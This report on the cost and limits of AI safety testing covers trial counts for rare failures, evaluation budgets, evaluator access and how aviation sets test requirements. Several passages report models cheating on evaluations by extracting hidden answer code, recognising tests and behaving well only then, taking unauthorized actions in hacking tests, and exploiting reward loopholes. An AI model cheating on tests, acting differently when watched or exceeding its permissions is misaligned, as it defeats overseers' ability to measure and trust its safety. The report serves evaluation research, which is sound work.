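AISI treats the problem as unsolved. It is developing ways to forecast results that take a lot of compute to obtain, and is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", beyond which more compute no longer lets a model complete harder tasks. Its study with Irregular describes a simpler guide, the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost falls at first as the budget grows, then rises once the extra tokens mostly go to attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible place to stop if the aim is to avoid waste. It is less suitable as a limit for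 safety tests, because an attacker who needs only one success against a valuable target may be willing to pay much more than the lowest cost.

Until better methods exist, a developer could run every task with a modest compute budget, and also run a random sample, including the longest tasks, with a very large one. If the results on the sample match the prediction from the smaller runs, the developer has some reason to trust those runs for the other tasks. If they don't, the developer learns that it needs the larger budget while it still has time to get the chips.

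## How many trials a test needs and what a full round costs

Larger token budgets help testers find out what a model can do at its best. To measure how often it misbehaves or its safeguards fail, testers need more attempts. A single success is enough to prove that a model can break into a server. If it never does so during testing, testers still can't rule out a break-in, but they can estimate an upper limit on how often one would happen.

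### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that one attempt is clean is 1 − p, so the chance that n attempts are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who see no failures can ask how large p could be before such a lucky run became implausible. By convention, they draw the line at a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

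Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, if a test produces no failures, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 divided by the number of attempts. After 300 attempts without a failure, that limit is 1 in 100. If the true rate were 1 in 100 or higher, at most 5 percent of 300-attempt tests would finish without a failure. The 95 percent figure is not the probability that the model is safe, which also depends on what the testers had reason to believe beforehand.

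The exact numbers of trials below, except the last, come from *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a paper from the research lab of the security company APIsec. The right-hand column assumes that customers use the model a million times a day.

| Failure rate ruled out | Clean trials needed | Failures a day that could still occur |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | Up to 10,000 |
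| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | Up to 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | Up to 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | Up to 10 |
| 1 in 1 million | About 3 million | Up to 1 |

To be confident that a model will fail less than once, on average, in N uses, a developer needs about 3N trials with no failures. If customers use the model a million times a day for a year, that is about 1.1 billion trials.

Public test sets are much smaller, and the largest of the eight that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. If a model has no failures on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, that rules out failure rates above 1 in 174. This is useful for common failures, but a developer learns very little from it about a catastrophe that might happen once in 100,000 uses.

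A single failure in n trials also raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3 ÷ n to about 4.7 ÷ n. Testers who see one failure in 30,000 trials can only rule out rates above roughly 1 in 6,300.

The 95 percent standard is a convention, but Kaur shows how to derive a standard from the harm each kind of mistake would do. Suppose releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and testers initially think the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. To justify release, a clean result then has to shift the odds toward "safe" by a factor of 100. If "unsafe" means failing once in 10,000 uses and "safe" means failing half as often, this takes about 92,000 trials without a failure, three times as many as the rule of three requires.

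Testing for several dangers at once further raises the number of trials needed. If a developer tests for five dangers at 95 percent confidence each, the chance that at least one of the five bounds is wrong could be as high as 25 percent. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, apply standard corrections for this. The simplest divides the 5 percent chance of error among the five dangers, which raises the requirement for ruling out 1 in 10,000 from 30,000 clean trials per danger to about 46,000. They also describe checking the results as they come in and stopping once the evidence is strong enough, which takes up to 40 percent fewer trials on average when the model lacks the ability. Applying their methods to published evaluations, they found that several widely cited claims that a dangerous ability was absent rested on too few trials.

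### When 30,000 trials are worth far fewer

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but testers often run the same prompt many times, or write dozens of variations on one idea. If a model refuses a request once, it will probably refuse it again, so the second refusal adds less information than a refusal of something new. Statisticians estimate the loss with a formula that Kaur applies to safety tests:

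effective trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of trials in each group of similar ones, and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Suppose testers run 1,000 prompts 30 times each and ρ is 0.3. Their 30,000 trials are equivalent to only about 3,100 independent ones, so seeing no failures rules out a failure rate above about 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 10,000. Running each prompt another thousand times would barely help, because any number of repeats would be equivalent to at most about 3,300 independent trials, but adding new prompts would help much more. Kaur cautions that the formula is only an approximation when failures are this rare.

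Tests of agents show the same pattern. Hugging Face cites a customer-service benchmark on which agents succeeded in 60 percent of single runs but solved only 25 percent of tasks in all eight runs. If every attempt had an independent 60 percent chance of success, they would have solved fewer than 2 percent of tasks all eight times. Some tasks were reliably easy for the agents, so repeating them added little information.

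Developers' reports often leave out what a reader needs to make this correction. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined developers' published zero and near-zero results. OpenAI's results came from repeated rollouts of a single task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and Google counted challenges, with 5 to 30 attempts at each. The rule of three can't be applied directly to any of these counts. Kaur gives an older example from Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts drew a harmful response. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt but didn't report how many of the 1,640 were harmful, so outsiders can't calculate the rate per response, which is the rate that matters to users.

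Human attackers raise a similar problem. An expert who spends a day trying to get past a filter, adapting each message to the last reply, has run one trial, even if they sent a hundred messages. But one such trial can provide strong evidence. Suppose, with invented rates, that an expert team gets past bad safeguards 90 percent of the time and good ones 10 percent of the time. The team is then nine times as likely to fail against good safeguards, so one failed attempt multiplies the odds that the safeguards are good by nine, and two independent failures multiply them by 81. By Kaur's calculation, an ordinary set of prompts might need about 4,400 trials to match one attempt by such a team. To measure the 90 percent rate, however, the developer has to have the team attack a model whose safeguards are known to be bad.

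Unrepresentative prompts are a worse problem than dependent ones. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) explains that a larger sample reduces the uncertainty due to chance but can't correct for prompts that differ from what users send. A model could pass 30,000 tests in English and still fail regularly in Swahili.

Small changes in a question's wording can greatly change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often small open models would answer harmful questions. Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. When asked how such beliefs could be "most potently spread", it had a 19 percent chance. Testers could have run the first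 question a million times without learning how the model would respond to the second.

Kaur compared two test sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user messages and found that the requests were over three times as similar to each other as to the messages. This is limited evidence against the test sets, because the messages came from ordinary use and attackers write differently. There is no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

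Clean trials also become weaker evidence when the developer changes the model. Zhao proposes that developers state which version a result covers and what changes would require a new assessment. A developer that finds a fault after 20,000 trials and removes it through further training can't run the remaining 10,000 on the new version and combine the results, because the training may have introduced other faults.

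### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Direct testing needs so many trials that researchers have looked for ways to estimate rare failures from smaller samples. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) observed that a prompt can be dangerous even if the model refuses it every time testers try it. Each prompt has some probability of producing a harmful answer, and most of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities. If testers can measure those probabilities in a small sample, they can estimate the highest probability in a much larger one.

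The forecast extrapolates how the risk from the worst prompt grows with the number of prompts. In a made-up example, the worst of 100 prompts has a 1 in 10⁴ chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10³ chance. The exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 4 to 3. Under the pattern Jones and colleagues found, it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in prompts, to 2.25 and then about 1.7. Testers who had tried only 1,000 prompts could therefore forecast that the worst of 100,000 would have about a 1 in 50 chance.

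Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast misuse across 90,000, and 86 percent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to warn a developer, but not to certify that a risk is below a limit. Most of their experiments measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same instructions. They also assumed that test prompts resemble real ones, and their largest forecasts covered a thousandfold increase in prompts, far too small to reach the billions of requests that popular models handle.

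Angell and colleagues use a different method, called importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make a version that often gives harmful answers, collect those answers, and weight each one by how likely the original model was to produce it compared with the altered one. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to give some answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For a single prompt, 500 samples were enough to estimate a failure rate of around 1 in 10,000.

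The method requires access to the model's weights, which a developer has but an external evaluator usually doesn't. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only prompts and responses. At each stage, it keeps the prompts with the most severe responses and searches for others like them. If a tenth of the prompts pass each stage, those that pass four stages represent 1 in 10,000 of the original prompts. The experiments used as few as 200 evaluations, but tested only for runaway and repetitive output. Because the prompts were artificial, the results can't show how often a failure would happen in real use.

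Savings like these are possible because failures cluster. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports that on variations of school mathematics problems, a small set of inputs caused a disproportionate share of the errors. By sampling mostly from those inputs and correcting for the uneven sampling, the researchers could measure error rates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 with relative standard errors of about 1 percent.

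To address the problem of unrepresentative prompts, OpenAI has reused real conversations. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues removed the old model's last reply from past ChatGPT conversations and had a new model write a replacement. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehavior. The predicted rates of misbehavior were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates they measured after release. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, for a fault in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while appearing to search.

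This approach also makes tests harder for a model to recognize. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labeled at least 98.9 percent of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, but only about 5 percent of real conversations. It labeled simulated conversations as tests at rates close to that for real ones.

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that each kind of misbehavior would stay as common as it was in the previous model. They did beat that assumption for misbehavior whose frequency changed substantially, which is where a developer most needs a warning. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations probably wouldn't appear in a simulation of one million.

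None of these studies shows that a developer can forecast very rare failures in long agent tasks. Angell et al. and Eshra et al. tested single responses, and OpenAI's experiment with 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions used a second model to simulate the agent's tools. For now, a developer that wants a strong bound on how often an agent fails would have to run most of the rollouts.

### What tests cost

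The best public cost figures come from an April 2026 review of evaluation costs on Hugging Face, which draws on the EvalEval Coalition's work on sharing test data. Kapoor and colleagues ran 21,730 rollouts for about $40,000, or $1.84 each. Hugging Face estimates that running the full set eight times would cost about $320,000.

Costs vary widely around the average. One pass through a customer-service benchmark cost between $0.31 and $180, depending on the model and scaffold, while one pass through GAIA, a set of questions that require web research, cost up to $2,829. Higher spending didn't reliably produce better results. On a web-browsing benchmark, an agent that cost $1,577 scored 40 percent, while another that cost $171 scored 42 percent.

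PaperBench, in which an agent reproduces 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, costs about $9,500 per evaluation. Running the agent costs $400 per paper, and grading its work costs another $66. Running the evaluation eight times would cost more than $75,000 for a single agent.

These prices are for models from 2024 and 2025, and today's agents can work for much longer. Kapoor and colleagues' rollouts used an average of about 115,000 tokens each, at about $16 per million tokens. A rollout that used all 50 million tokens AISI allowed in its hacking tests would cost $800 at that rate, more than 400 times their average. A developer doesn't pay the list price to run its own model, but testing takes up chips it could use for other work.

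Researchers can shrink some question-and-answer tests 100- to 200-fold but agent tests only 2- to 3.5-fold, mainly because question-and-answer tests have many more redundant items. MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, has about 14,000 items. Many of them measure much the same thing, so researchers could estimate a model's score from 100 well-chosen questions with an error of about 2 percent.

Agent benchmarks are much smaller. CORE-Bench's hardest version has 45 papers and PaperBench has 20, so cutting either by a factor of 100 would leave less than one task. Each rollout is also long, and its result depends partly on chance and on the scaffold, so testers who drop tasks may need to repeat the remaining ones more times. When the agent has to train a model during the test, the training uses the most compute, and using fewer questions doesn't reduce that amount.

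### A worked budget

The budget below estimates the cost of one full round of tests. A "run" is one attempt at a whole test by one version of the model, and a "checkpoint" is a copy of the model saved at some stage of training.

| Item | Assumption | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers | 5 | The four in the EU's code, plus automated AI research |
| Tests per danger | 10 | Invented |
| Versions | 2 | With and without safeguards |
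| Checkpoints | 3 | Invented: one during training, one before internal use, one before release |
| Repeats | 8 | The number Hugging Face uses for a statistically credible evaluation |
| Price per run | $10,000 | Slightly more than one PaperBench evaluation |

The round has 5 × 10 × 2 × 3 × 8 = 2,400 runs and costs $24 million, excluding the cost of staff and of designing and monitoring the tests.

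The case for testing two versions comes from *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), which compared four older models' knowledge of dangerous chemistry with their willingness to use it. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o had about the same knowledge, so a test of knowledge alone would have missed that GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15 percent.

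Eight repeats are a compromise. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), the most capable model tested caused irreversible damage on only one of 20 agent tasks, and a single run of that task missed the damage 84 percent of the time. Eight runs would still miss it 25 percent of the time, and 18 are needed to reduce the miss rate below 5 percent. Fewer repeats may be enough for testing simple refusals. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that testing a small Llama model with one response per prompt led to wrong judgments on about 7.5 percent of prompts, and using three responses reduced this to about 5 percent.

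The $24 million round would equal 24 to 48 percent of the cost of training a frontier model, using Hugging Face's unsourced estimate of $50 million to $100 million. That estimate is probably too low for the largest current models. If training cost $500 million, the hypothetical figure used earlier, the round would equal about 5 percent of it.

Yearly research compute is a firmer basis for comparison. Anthropic's research compute costs about $16.2 billion a year at its rate in the second quarter of 2026. A full round of tests would cost 0.15 percent of that, or about as much as 13 hours of research compute. If half of OpenAI's expected $50 billion of compute spending in 2026 goes to research, the round would cost about 0.1 percent of that half. Anthropic could run a full round every month for less than 2 percent of its research compute.

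### What changes the total most

The total is proportional to every item in the budget, so doubling the repeats has the same effect as doubling the price. The items that matter most are therefore those that could plausibly vary the most. The table assumes that each test has 50 tasks, which makes the price $200 per attempt.

| Change | Cost of the round |
|---|---|
| None | $24 million |
| 3 repeats | $9 million |
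| 18 repeats | $54 million |
| $1.84 per attempt, as Kapoor and colleagues paid on average | $0.2 million |
| $800 per attempt, for 50 million tokens | $96 million |
| Rule out failures of 1 in 10,000 | $50 million |
| Rule out failures of 1 in 100,000 | $320 million |
| Rule out failures of 1 in 1 million | $3 billion |

The last three rows add trials only for the final version with safeguards, the one customers will use. In the basic round, that version makes 4,000 attempts for each danger. If those attempts were independent and produced no failures, they would rule out failure rates above about 1 in 1,300. Ruling out rates above 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 attempts per danger, which raises the cost for all five dangers from $4 million to $30 million. If the attempts include repeats of the same tasks, the developer needs more of them.

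The number of repeats changes the total cost by a factor of six, and the price per attempt changes it by a factor of over 400, but there is no natural limit to how rare the failure being tested for can be. A full round of tests for a failure that happens once in a million uses would take over 18 percent of Anthropic's yearly research compute, and a model that passed could still fail up to once a day if it were used a million times a day. Stopping early when the results are clear might save 40 percent, but the round would still cost about $1.8 billion.

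Ruling out rare failures is expensive mainly when each attempt is a long agent task. A short question and answer might use 2,000 tokens and cost about 3 cents. Three million of these trials would cost about $100,000 for each danger tested, not counting grading. A developer can therefore afford to check whether its model gives out dangerous instructions once in a million requests, provided it has enough varied and realistic prompts. Getting the same assurance about an agent that works for hours costs thousands of times more. If importance sampling worked as well for agents as it does for short answers, it would reduce the $3 billion cost to between $150 million and $300 million. Until someone shows that it does, developers will have to rely on monitoring to catch the rarest agent failures.

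## Whether compute, time or good tests is the limit

The hypothetical $24 million round of tests would cost Anthropic about as much as 13 hours of research compute. If a company that can afford this still tests its models poorly, the problem may be too little time, too few people to read the results, or tests that no longer reveal much about the model. Reserving more compute would do little to solve any of these.

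### How long testers get

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it gave to safety tests from months to days (Chivers, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). The newspaper had spoken to eight OpenAI staff and outside testers (TechBriefly, *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns*, 2025). GPT-4 had six months of testing in 2023 (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*). OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company balanced speed and thoroughness well. Automation makes tests faster to run and grade, but it helps less when testers have to explain a strange result.

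External evaluators were under similar pressure in July 2026. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some described getting days instead of weeks for testing. They often shared a single connection to the model with other testers, and the developer capped their usage. If the cap let one group process 500 tokens per second (an invented figure), the group would get through about 600 million tokens in two weeks, or 15 percent of the 4 billion in the earlier example. More compute would help this group a lot, but a developer could double its reserve without raising the cap. A developer that intends its reserve to cover external evaluators therefore has to specify their share.

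METR had three weeks to test OpenAI's o3 in 2025, according to The Decoder. It had ten business days for Claude Mythos 5.1, half the example period in the EU's code, according to the model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). METR ran three tests of its own in that time, but based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. The US government wants developers to voluntarily give it 30 days to examine frontier models before release, R&D World reports.

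Anthropic declined to give the UK's AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). AISI therefore could not have tested the model before release, however much compute it had. Weeks earlier, AISI had reported 19 unauthorized actions by AI agents in its hacking tests, 17 of them by the model's predecessor, Mythos 5.

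Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that short windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks all arise because companies give evaluators access voluntarily, so evaluators have to "stay on their good side".

More time doesn't guarantee better access. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. In November the company signed agreements with four outside groups. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but finds that they fall short of Altman's pledge. One of the groups, Apollo Research, had a four-month pilot, far longer than most evaluators get, but later complained that OpenAI had narrowed it. As a result, Apollo might be unable to determine whether the models can act against users, or whether safeguards would detect it, according to EconoTimes'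 *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

### Why more chips can't always save days

Testers can run a thousand separate attempts at once if they have enough chips. They can't split one long attempt in the same way, because an agent has to see the result of each step before it chooses the next. The time for one batch of attempts is therefore roughly:

days = the larger of L and W ÷ C

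Here L is the length of the longest attempt in days, W is the total work in chip-days, and C is the number of chips.

One of Anthropic's biology tests is a good example. The model has to predict whether altered versions of a virus's shell will still assemble properly. Each attempt gets one H100 chip for its calculations and up to 24 hours to use its tools. Anthropic ran eight attempts under each of five conditions, or 40 in all. If every attempt took the full day, the batch would take 40 days on one chip and one day on 40 chips. On 80 chips it would still take one day. (This leaves out the chips that run the model itself.)

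Testers also rarely get everything right in one batch. They read the transcripts, discover that a tool was broken or a prompt confused the model, fix it and try again. With R batches and A days of work between them, the total is:

R × L + (R − 1) × A

Four batches of one-day attempts take 10 days if two days of work follow each of the first three. If the model works on each task for five days, the total rises to 26 days, and doubling the chips doesn't shorten it. The testers can save time by running the first two batches earlier, on a previous version of the model. If they find the broken tools then, the final version needs only two batches, and testing it takes 12 days.

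A developer can use more compute per token to make a model respond faster, by having each chip handle fewer requests at once. But this doesn't speed up the tools the model has to wait for, such as a program that takes six hours to run.

Testers' time can also run out. If each of the 2,400 runs in the $24 million round has 50 tasks, the round produces 120,000 transcripts. Reading 1 percent of them, at 20 minutes each, would take ten people a week. A developer that doubles the number of runs without hiring anyone must either read a smaller share or rely more on AI graders. Some tests need people throughout. For biological weapons, Anthropic considers its automated tests necessary but insufficient, so it also has experts and non-experts work with the model and report on what it can do.

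### Tests that models have outgrown

Models now score so high on some tests that repeating the tests reveals almost nothing. Mythos 5.1 wrote a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) in 245 of 250 attempts on Anthropic's test using the Firefox browser. Another thousand attempts would measure that 98 percent success rate more precisely, but wouldn't show how well the model could handle harder targets. OpenAI's Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which also tests whether models can exploit known flaws. The model might have already come across some of these flaws, so OpenAI built a new version of the test using flaws from the previous three months.

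David Slater, co-founder of the security-testing company Armadin, said in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) that his company's agents had surpassed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. He wants new benchmarks to measure longer attacks in realistic networks and the effort each attack takes.

Saturated tests are a particular problem for a developer trying to show that its model lacks a dangerous ability. Failing a hard test is some evidence that the model is safe, but a model can pass an easy test without being dangerous. When Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could run online influence campaigns, a version without safeguards scored in the range associated with the company's higher risk level. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and used simulated human targets.

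Anthropic had a similar problem with its February 2026 risk report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The model had saturated most tests of its ability to work autonomously. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

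The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest probability employees could choose was "less than 50 percent", so someone who put the chance at 45 percent would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 0.1 percent. Anthropic followed up with the five employees who initially gave other answers. Four then agreed that the chance was below 50 percent, and the fifth never directly answered.

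METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because of evidence from outside the report. This evidence was METR's own test results and months of public use without any credible account of the model automating research. METR recommended surveying more people, wording the questions more neutrally and adding an option such as "less than 1 percent", none of which requires more compute.

Anthropic has since built a better test, CoBench, in which a model gets the company's code, logs and internal messages from a past date and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model capable of replacing its researchers would score at least 85 percent, and Mythos 5.1 scored less. An external evaluator couldn't build this test without the company's records.

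### What harder tests cost

Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, based on serious unpublished software flaws. His team would have to buy information about them on the exploit market, where a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. Fifty such flaws would cost $2.5 million to $5 million, or 10 to 21 percent of the $24 million round. The flaws are also awkward to use as test questions, because reporting one may make its details public and put them in the next model's training data, while keeping it secret leaves everyone who uses the software exposed.

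Developers can avoid some of these purchases by asking the model to find software flaws itself. Another of Anthropic's tests gives the model about 830 starting points in open-source software, with no hints about where the flaws are. Mythos 5.1 earned the top grade on only 17 of them, so this test can still measure much stronger models.

Compute can also improve the tests. Anthropic found that about half of the computer-use environments in which it trained Mythos 5.1 rewarded cheating or left room for it. Its earlier checks had missed many of these loopholes because they used weaker models. Weaker models found more loopholes when Anthropic gave them much more test-time compute, along with better prompts and tools. Testers could use the same method to look for loopholes in a test before relying on it.

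### When the model cheats or recognizes the test

A test result can be almost meaningless if the model exploits loopholes in the test. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete half the time, of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. More attempts would have narrowed the range of error around each estimate but wouldn't have settled which one to use. METR considered none of them robust, and judged the model partly from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and from the long-term trend.

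Tests of a model's behavior are also less reliable if the model recognizes that it is being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely deceived anyone in Apollo's tests, but Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reports that Apollo couldn't rule out that this was partly because the model recognized the tests. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that the newer Claude Sonnet 5 seemed largely able to tell tests from real use, judging by its internal activity, although this had only modest effects on its behavior. OpenAI acknowledges that such awareness limits what its alignment tests of Astra can show.

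Testers can't measure this awareness just by counting how often a model mentions it. Forkast reports that in Apollo's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested in 16 percent of samples, down from 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have noticed less often, or noticed without mentioning it. When Anthropic decoded the internal activity of an early version of Mythos 5.1, it found cases where the model believed it was in a test, never said so, and behaved well. In other cases, the model thought its environment was fake and took an unauthorized action. Tests could therefore make a model look either better or worse than it is.

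More repeats don't correct this kind of error. Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction p of real tasks, recognizes a fraction a of tests, and always behaves well when it recognizes one. Testers will then measure a rate of:

(1 − a) × p

If a model fails 1 percent of the time but recognizes 90 percent of tests and behaves safely in them, developers will measure a failure rate of 0.1 percent. They would see about one failure in 1,000 attempts and about 100 in 100,000. The larger sample gives a precise estimate, but it is still ten times too low. Developers could correct for this if they knew how often the model recognizes tests, but they usually don't. If it recognizes every test, they will see no failures however many attempts they run.

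Repeats are even less useful when the attempts resemble one another. Anthropic decided not to publish full results from tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 in which the model could blackmail someone, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. In a passage that Willison (2025), a programmer and blogger, quotes, the company explains that the tests were variants of three scenarios, and that the model had shown clear signs of recognizing all three. It would probably have recognized more variants too. Testers would do better to write new scenarios or, as OpenAI has done, replay real conversations, which models rarely recognize as tests.

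### Finding the limit by doubling

For any particular test, a developer can look for the limit by asking what would change if it doubled the compute, the days or the staff and kept everything else the same. Test quality can't be doubled, so the developer can instead ask what would change if half the tasks were harder or more realistic. More of a resource is worth having if doubling it could change the decision about the model.

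Some tests benefit from more compute. OpenAI used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on A100 chips to search GPT-5.6 for universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that get past a model's safeguards on almost any request. That would cost about $1 million at an assumed $1.50 an hour. With twice the compute, OpenAI could try about twice as many attacks. The table compares this search with other examples from this section.

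| Test | Twice the compute | Twice the days | Twice the staff | Better tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic search for jailbreaks | Twice as many attacks | Little change | More time to study the successful attacks | New kinds of attack |
| Four batches of five-day attempts, with 14 days available | No change | All four batches finish | Slightly shorter gaps between batches | Fewer batches lost to bugs |
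| Firefox exploits, at 98 percent | A more precise 98 percent | Little change | People to write harder tasks | Room to measure stronger models |
| Time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | Less error around each of three estimates | More time to look for cheating | More attempts checked for cheating | A single usable estimate |
| Survey about Opus 4.6 | No change | More experience with the model | 32 vague answers | Answers that separate 45 percent from 1 percent |
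| Behavior test that the model recognizes | A more precise wrong answer | Little change | More varied scenarios | A rate closer to real use |

Testers can use small trials to find out whether compute, time or good tests is the limit before starting a full round. They could run a random sample of tasks with twice the tokens, have a second person check a batch of transcripts, or write ten harder tasks and see whether the score falls. If no single change makes a difference, they should try two together. For example, an external evaluator with a capped connection and a one-week window may need both a higher cap and more days to run long attempts.

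The results should affect how a developer sets up its reserve. If the reserve consists only of chip-hours, testers can't use it to buy the unpublished software flaws or virologist's time they may need. If it consists only of money, they may be unable to get enough chips in the weeks before a release. A developer could reserve chips for the tests it has already planned and add a cash budget for building new ones.

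## How aviation decides how much to test

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides how much testing is enough by starting from what would happen if part of an aircraft failed. The worse the outcome, the rarer the failure has to be, and the more evidence the manufacturer has to produce. Aviation regulators don't set the amount of testing as a percentage of a manufacturer's budget.

When a manufacturer applies for approval of a new type of aircraft, it agrees with the regulator on the certification basis, which is the list of rules the design must meet, including special conditions for features the existing rules don't cover. The manufacturer then proposes how it will show compliance with each rule, by analysis, inspection, testing or comparison with aircraft already in service. It therefore knows most of what it will have to test long before the first flight.

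### From severity to probability

The main rule for an airliner's systems is section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which describes one accepted way of complying, sorts failures into five classes.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Evidence the FAA expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Passengers lose their in-flight entertainment | No limit | A review of the design and installation |
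| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | The same |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | A similar system's service record, or an analysis that is mostly qualitative |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | A detailed analysis, usually with calculated probabilities |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | The same, and no single failure may be the cause |

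The one-in-a-billion limit comes from the Concorde program in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore wanted all catastrophic system failures together to happen less than once in 10 million hours. Checking that total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal part of the allowance:

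(1 ÷ 10 million) ÷ 100 = 1 ÷ 1 billion

The limit is therefore based on an accident rate, a rough estimate and a convenient assumption. Regulators have kept it because aircraft designed under these rules have had an acceptable safety record.

A fleet of 1,000 airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years will fly 75 million hours in total. A type of catastrophic failure whose probability is exactly at the limit would have about a 7 percent chance of happening in that fleet. If 100 types of failure were at the limit, the fleet would have seven or eight accidents on average. The FAA stresses that the limits are not targets for accident rates, and that a calculation isn't enough by itself. If experience indicates that a catastrophic failure can happen, the design doesn't comply, whatever the calculated probability.

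### Software levels

Software doesn't wear out, so it fails because of mistakes in its requirements, design or code. The FAA accepts an industry standard, DO-178C, rather than asking manufacturers to calculate the probability of such a mistake. The standard assigns each piece of software a level based on the worst failure it could cause. Each level has a list of objectives, such as showing that the software's requirements are accurate and that the finished program meets them. For some objectives, someone other than the person who did the work must check it.

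The numbers of objectives below come from Rapita Systems, which sells software-testing tools. Published counts of the independent checks differ slightly, and Rapita's are higher.

| Level | Worst failure the software could cause | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check | How much of the code the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 to 33 | Every condition within every decision |
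| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 to 21 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 to 8 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 to 5 | No set amount |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 | No set amount |

Moving from Level B to Level A adds only two objectives, but it also adds 12 independent checks and makes the tests considerably harder. Suppose a decision in the code depends on five yes-or-no conditions. At Level B, testers can cover it with two tests, one for each outcome. At Level A, they have to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which takes at least six tests. Trying every combination would take 32. With 20 conditions, Level A requires at least 21 tests, while trying every combination would take over a million, so even the strictest level is far from exhaustive.

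### One function, from hazard to test

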